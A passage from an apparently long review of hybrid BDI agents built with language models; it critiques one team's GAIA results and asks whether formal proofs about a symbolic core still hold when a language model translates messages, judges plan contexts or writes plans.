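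The second round added one correct answer and the third added none. According to Lawton and colleagues, this demonstrates that "iterative self-correction is effective". But one more correct answer is very little evidence, since a second attempt can also succeed by luck. In *Cognitive Kernel-Pro*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested another agent on the same level, using a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained further. It answered 23 questions correctly in one attempt and 27 when any of three attempts counted. To show that the feedback helps, the Utah team would have to compare it with retrying without feedback.

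The first simulation round and the single pass without inherited plans both started with an empty library, and they scored six and five respectively. Chance could easily produce a one-question gap, since the 95% confidence interval for a score of 5 out of 53 runs from about 4% to 20%.

Runs with equal scores can still differ in which questions they get right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports four complete runs of a much stronger agent on level 1, with scores of 44, 43, 43 and 43. Even the two closest runs had five questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The Utah report doesn't list the questions its agent answered correctly, so its two single passes may have solved different ones.

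### What the inherited plans contributed

The 52 inherited plans came from the simulation run. They did not raise the score, but Lawton and colleagues conclude from the traces that they improved the agent's reasoning. Their illustration is the Kipchoge question. The agent without inherited plans gave the answer based on the speed of light. The agent with them looked up the right pace and distance and answered 16.95, which the scorer rejected because the expected answer was 17. (The report gives the unit as hours, but it must mean thousands of hours, since a marathon runner covers only about 350 km in 16.95 hours.)

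This is an improvement on that question. Tier 1 would also miss this case if the plan resembled the printed one, because the postcondition of S4 requires a belief called `rounded_result` but does not require the number to be round.

The simulation is much weaker evidence that plans transfer to new questions, because it used the same 53 questions and the agent may have inherited a plan that the model wrote for the question it was answering. The printed plan includes Kipchoge's name, which would be a good hint for answering that question again. The team suggests that the score did not rise because the plans and the question types overlapped too little, which is surprising because both runs used the same questions.

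One possible explanation is that most plans were too specific to reuse. A library of 52 plans for 53 questions would fit this, although the model may have removed some plans during reviews. The program already counts how often the agent uses each plan, so the team could check this without running anything new.

Variations on the same questions would be a better test of transfer. *Agent Behavior as Code* used a language model to propose three close variants of each GAIA question, to measure how well an agent could reuse code it had generated earlier. This produced 129 new level-1 questions after processing. Another agent supplied the answers, so they are not fully reliable. But a person could write and check twenty variants, including the snail in the Sahara, in a day or two.

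### There is no baseline without the BDI loop

Lawton and colleagues built their test program to allow comparisons between different kinds of agent, but they don't report the obvious one. That would be Qwen3-8B with the same three tools in a simple loop, without beliefs, intentions or a plan library.

The closest published figure comes from *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), where Qwen3-8B scored 35.9% on level 1 in a ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Several differences favour the ReAct agent:

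- It could read web pages in a browser, whereas the Utah agent's search tool returned short snippets.
- A language model judged its answers, and may have been more lenient than GAIA's scorer, which requires a nearly exact match.
- It probably answered only questions without attached files. *ReThinker* (2026) gives 39 as the number of text-only questions on level 1, and 35.9% is 14 out of 39.

The files alone can't explain the gap, because even if all five of the Utah agent's correct answers were to text-only questions, it would have scored only 12.8% on the 39 questions of that kind. The browser probably doesn't explain most of it either. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, removing the browser from a further-trained version of the model lowered its average over all GAIA levels from 38.8% to 33.0%. The judge, the search engine and the prompts may account for the rest. These figures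 don't show that the BDI loop made Qwen3-8B worse, but they give no reason to think that it helped.

Lawton and colleagues mainly blame the tools. Web searches often returned wrong or irrelevant information, or failed altogether. The agent also tended to search the web when the data was in an attached file. They conclude that the score is not an accurate measure of BDI as a cognitive model. That's fair, but for the same reason the score isn't evidence in favour of the BDI design.

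Some of the failures also came from the loop itself. For example, a step sometimes stored its result under an unexpected name, so the steps that depended on it never started. A simple loop that keeps everything in one conversation would avoid this problem because it doesn't pass results by name. The report does not give the number of failures of each type, so it's hard to say how often mismatched names were the cause.

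The team argues for the architecture on the grounds that errors add up over a long task unless something catches them. Ichida and colleagues explained NatBDI's failures with nested plans the same way. But the loop also adds model calls, each of which can introduce an error. The Kipchoge question takes at least nine calls: one each for extracting beliefs, forming the intention, searching the library and writing a plan, and at least five for the steps. If each were right 90% of the time, all nine would be right only 39% of the time. The checks would have to catch enough errors to make up for this, and most of them test only whether a result exists. Level-1 questions are also a poor test of whether the loop helps with long tasks, since people can usually answer them in five steps or fewer.

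The team plans to compare their prompts with free-form ones, generated plans with handwritten ones, and small models with larger ones, and to run longer simulations. None of these experiments, as described, removes the BDI loop. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) has a more suitable design for testing the loop's effect. It pairs each of three scaffolds (the software around a model) with each of five models and gives every pair three attempts at each question, for a total of 6,255 runs. Comparing the Utah loop with one simple loop on GAIA's level 1, with one model and three attempts, would take 318 runs.

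### What "verifiable" means here

Lawton and colleagues write that BDI theory offers a framework for "structured, persistent, verifiable reasoning". They also count "machine-verifiable satisfaction conditions" among the benefits of their prompts.

The phrase about satisfaction conditions is accurate in the narrow sense that a machine can evaluate `ground_belief(final_answer) is known` without a language model. But someone who has read only the abstract would probably expect the machine to verify that the agent achieved its goal, which was to calculate how long Kipchoge would take to reach the Moon. The condition does not refer to Kipchoge or the Moon, and it would suit an unrelated question equally well.

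"Verifiable reasoning" is more misleading. The Utah agent's Prolog interpreter evaluates single conditions against the agent's current beliefs. Unlike model checking, this happens during a run, and the result applies only to that run. If S1 passes today, it may still fail tomorrow, when the search engine may return a different page. The team names no property of the agent's behaviour in the report that it has proved or intends to prove.

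The team does not claim to have proved anything, and the main text describes the checks clearly. Run-time checks are useful because they can stop a bad value before the next step uses it, though how useful a check is depends on the condition it tests.

Lawton and colleagues say that autonomous vehicles and clinical applications need structured agents. In a hospital, `ground_belief(dose) is known` would be an unsafe condition for giving a drug, because it checks only that the dose is known. A pharmacist would want the program to compare the dose with the patient's weight and a maximum. Tier 2 could express that rule, but a person should write it, and the program should build the Prolog query directly from the stored values so that the model cannot mistranslate it.

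## Would a proof about the symbolic core still hold in these systems?

The published accounts of the seven systems report no proof about any of the agents. Whether such a proof would hold depends mainly on what the language model's output can change. A proof can allow in advance for any belief the model might add, but if the model adds a new plan, the agent may then be running a program that the proof didn't cover.

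The delivery robot from the first section illustrates the difference. The robot and the three versions of it below are invented. Suppose someone has proved that the original robot, whose only plan is `+!deliver(X) : available(X) <- fetch(X)`, adopts a plan for delivering an item only when it believes the item is available. Suppose a developer then adds a language model to the robot.

### Translator, judge or author

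In one version, the language model translates what people type into messages, as in ChatBDI. If it mistranslates a clerk's question about the parcel as a statement, the robot may set off for an empty shelf, but the property still holds because the robot believed the parcel was available. It would hold after any message that adds a belief or a goal, since the interpreter still tests the plan's context in the same way. For a fixed list of items, a checker can cover all these messages by assuming that any of them may arrive at any time. Dennis and colleagues treated their search robot's sensors this way.

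An unpredictable translator therefore need not invalidate a proof. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, list hallucination and lack of determinism among the challenges for BDI agents that use language models. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify such agents, deterministic automata-based methods assume that a system's behaviour is fully known and predictable. But checking the delivery robot only requires knowing which messages are possible, not which one the model will produce. If a hallucinated belief sends the robot on a pointless trip, the proof still holds.

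Messages that contain plans are more of a problem. The delivery robot's property would probably still hold after ChatBDI adds its plans at start-up, but someone would have to check the extended program to be sure. The proof would also have to rule out any later message that contains a plan, because the plan might be a delivery plan with no condition.

In another version, as in NatBDI, the model acts as a classifier that judges whether the plan's context holds. The context is now the English sentence "the parcel is available", and one of the robot's beliefs is "the parcel was on the shelf this morning". The classifier may well judge that the sentence follows from the belief. The robot then adopts the plan although nothing in its belief base says that the parcel is available now. The property would still hold if "believes" were defined as "the classifier returns yes", but it would then hold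 for every classifier, including one that always returns yes. A more useful proof needs some guarantee that the classifier returns yes only when the belief supports the sentence.

Finally, the model may write plans, as in JaKtA. Suppose it writes this one:

`+!deliver(X) : true <- fetch(X)`

When the robot does not believe the parcel is available, only the new plan applies, so the robot adopts it and the property fails.

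### Four questions for the seven systems

How far each system is from a usable proof depends on whether the part that decides has a formal semantics, whether the program is fixed before it runs, what inputs a proof would have to allow for, and whether anyone has already proved a property. The published accounts report no such proof for any of the seven systems, though the accounts of Frering and colleagues' robot are by other researchers.

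- ChatBDI's agents run in Jason, whose language has a formal semantics, but the translation between users and agents has none yet. Because messages can add plans, the program is not fixed either. A proof would have to allow for every message that the translator might produce.
- The command-taking robot also decides in Jason, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that its plans change during a run. If its connecting code rejects everything except valid `goto` commands, it is the easiest of the seven to check, but its program is not public.
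- Lilobot updates the simulated child's beliefs with fixed rules, which someone could turn into a formal model. The rules respond to a list of 38 intents, and a checker could assume that any of them, or "unknown", may follow any message. The resulting proof would cover the child's state of mind but not the sentences that the language model writes for the child.
- ASTRA is a variant of AgentSpeak, though a proof would also have to account for its loops and for the Java code in its modules. None of the published examples adds plans to the library during a run. The model can return any text at all, so a proof would depend on the checks that the programmer writes after each call.
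- NatBDI has a precise rule for when a plan applies, but the rule contains a neural network whose answers nobody has characterised. The handwritten plans stay fixed, but a proof would also have to allow for any action that the fallback network might choose.
- JaKtA's interpreter follows AgentSpeak, so its decisions have a well-defined meaning for any given set of plans. A proof from before the run would cover the agent only until the model writes a plan.
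- The Utah agent selects its plans by prompting a language model, which has no formal semantics, and the model also writes the plans during the run. The algorithm that Lawton and colleagues print does stop after a set number of cycles. One could prove that the agent respects this limit whatever the model returns, provided that every call to the model or a tool eventually ends.

The cycle limit is a modest property, but it holds because ordinary code enforces it. Ordinary code would also have to enforce any other property one could hope to prove about these agents without first analysing the language model.

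### What surveys and recent work contain

The most systematic overview is the survey by Agiollo and Omicini. They ran four queries on five bibliographic search engines, read the first five pages of results for each, and followed up the references in other surveys. Half of the 98 papers they ended up with use language models. They then sorted the papers by the part of a BDI agent that machine learning supplies, and a paper could count more than once:

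| Part of the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| Planning | 62 |
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Choosing which desires to commit to | 3 |
| Generating the options to choose from | 0 |

Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid the last few parts because these ideally require formal checks, which black-box models make very difficult. That is plausible, but the counts don't establish it. So many groups could be using language models for planning just because the models are good at producing text that looks like a plan. None of the survey's six research questions covers verification, so the survey doesn't report how many of the 98 papers prove anything.

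Of the 62 planning papers in the survey, 51 have a model generate plans, usually as free text, and only a few produce a rigorous symbolic format. Agiollo and Omicini consider textual plans difficult to verify and recommend symbolic ones because existing formal methods can handle them. By this standard, JaKtA's plans are easier to verify than the Utah agent's, although a language model writes the plans in both.

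In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, a reflection on the field that lists hallucination as a challenge, Bădică and colleagues call the language model ChatBDI's core "reasoning engine" and write that it updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions. ChatBDI's developers describe the model as a translator and say that Jason selects the intentions. If the model did select them, no proof about the plans' contexts would apply to the agent.

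No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to model-check a BDI agent containing a language model, although a short search could have missed some. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) similarly reports no known work that uses formal verification methods for multi-agent systems to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper's own software checks individual messages as they arrive, but does not verify all possible conversations.

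The closest example to a verified system has no BDI structure. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a formal model of a task, which gives its states, its actions and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The tool describes the first state to a language model in words, reads an action from the reply, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the procedure for each of them. A model checker then tests whether the result meets a safety requirement. "Memoryless" means that the language model chooses an action based only on the current state. The tool explores only the states that the language model's choices can reach, but it needs an answer from the language model for each one, and a new version of the language model would require a new run.

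A similar approach might supply the missing account of the classifier in an agent like NatBDI. Suppose the delivery robot can only ever hold 40 different belief sentences, and its plans contain 10 context sentences. That makes 400 pairs, fewer than NatBDI's classifier processed in a single task. A developer could run the classifier on every pair in advance, have a person correct the wrong answers, and store the results in a table for the robot to use instead of the classifier. The table would give a checker a complete description of the test. This would not work for a robot that stores whatever people say to it, because nobody could list the sentences beforehand.

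In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates an English plan into a graph of states and a logical formula, and a model checker compares the two. With GPT-5 as the translator, the method classified plans from a simplified benchmark with an F1 score of 96.3% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). That is good for a classifier, but the checker only examines GPT-5's translation, so a mistake there can make a bad plan pass.

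### Checking a plan before the agent uses it

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, though not from BDI agents, of how often a generated plan would ignore a condition like `available(X)`. The researchers gave four language models 50 planning tasks in plain English, such as assigning hospital patients to beds. A hidden formal model of each task determined whether each action was possible when it came up.

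When the language models had to write a complete plan in advance, between 46% and 64% of their plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, depending on the prompting method. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Far fewer plans contained only possible actions but missed the goal. So the most common error was the kind that a plan's context is supposed to prevent.

In a second set-up, the models acted one step at a time and could ask about the current state at any point, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The team also added a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it. Impossible actions ended 66% of the solvable episodes with the critic and 67% without it. This result is a reason to doubt checks in which a language model assesses its own work, such as the third tier of the Utah agent's verifier.

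The percentages are probably out of date, since current models would presumably make fewer such errors. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models that do not reason at length before answering (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions) and ran each configuration once per task. But even a low error rate would matter for a proof, because a single plan without the condition is enough to violate the delivery robot's property.

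Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that a reliable validator should intercept impossible actions. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for agents that use software tools, for instance in airline customer service. A language model drafts formal rules from the company's policy, and people then correct and complete them. For each request, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language, and the automated prover Dafny checks the plan before the agent calls any tool.

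In their example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels if it is at most 24 hours old. The policy also requires the agent to confirm first that none of the flights has already taken place. The verifier follows every path through the plan and records the tool calls on each one. The path that ends in a cancellation includes no such confirmation, so the verifier rejects the plan and reports the missing check to the planner. It also rejects plans that could get stuck or call a tool with invalid inputs.

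If the planner can't repair the plan within a set number of attempts, Soteria continues with the best partly verified version. A separate monitor checks each tool call during the run and blocks any that would break a rule. On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria never broke a rule, while the alternatives complied at most 93% of the time. This is unsurprising because the monitor enforces the same rules that define compliance. Soteria's task completion rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. He and colleagues attribute this to the plan, which gives the agent another route when the monitor blocks a call.

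JaKtA could use a much simpler version of this check, because its parser already turns each answer into a symbolic plan. Before adding a plan to the library, the program could reject any plan for `deliver(X)` whose context lacks `available(X)`. The delivery robot's property would then hold for every `deliver(X)` plan the model wrote, but a plan for another goal could still contain `fetch(X)`. It would be safer to attach the condition to the action and test it every time the agent calls the action. Either rule would take a few lines of code, but a developer would have to foresee the need for it.

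### For and against relying on a verified core

The case for the hybrid design starts with the small size of its symbolic core. A person can read the delivery robot's program in a minute and a checker can explore all of it, whereas nobody can do either with a large language model. Dennis and colleagues chose to verify only the decision-making part of an autonomous system because methods that model the whole system scale poorly as its decisions become more complex. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds the practical advantage that AJPF does its checking beforehand, so the proof takes no time during operation.

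A proof that allows for every possible message would also hold without changes if the language model were replaced. ChatBDI's developers have already switched models once, and test results for the old translator are weak evidence about the new one. Companies release new models often, so not having to redo the proof may be the most valuable thing about a verified core.

However, the proved property may not be the one people care about. The clerk wants the right parcel to arrive, but the proof shows only that the robot believed something before it set off. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests checking that an agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A robot that believed every message it received would satisfy this property as soon as someone told it that it had arrived.

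This objection applied to BDI agents long before language models, and the answer was to state the missing assumptions and test them separately. An engineer can measure a sensor's error rate under known conditions, but a translator's errors depend on how people phrase things, which is much harder to sample. If the translator made errors as often as ChatBDI's does, the proof would still be sound, but the assumption connecting it to the real shelf would often be false.

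Even a stricter verifier depends on accurate input. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) argues that safety cannot come from within a probabilistic system and has to rest on an independent, symbolic one. In its design, a logical engine checks a language model's plans against formal rules and a scene description that the system generates at runtime. If that description omits an obstacle, the engine may approve a plan that runs into it.

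Developers can, however, choose which assumption a proof depends on. Jason records where each belief came from, and a plan's context can require a particular source:

`+!deliver(X) : available(X)[source(percept)] <- fetch(X)`

The robot now sets out only if its own sensors reported the item, so a mistranslated remark from a clerk cannot satisfy the condition. Trusting the robot on this point requires evidence about the sensors but not about the language model. The request would still pass through the translator, so the robot might fetch a parcel that is on the shelf but that nobody asked for.
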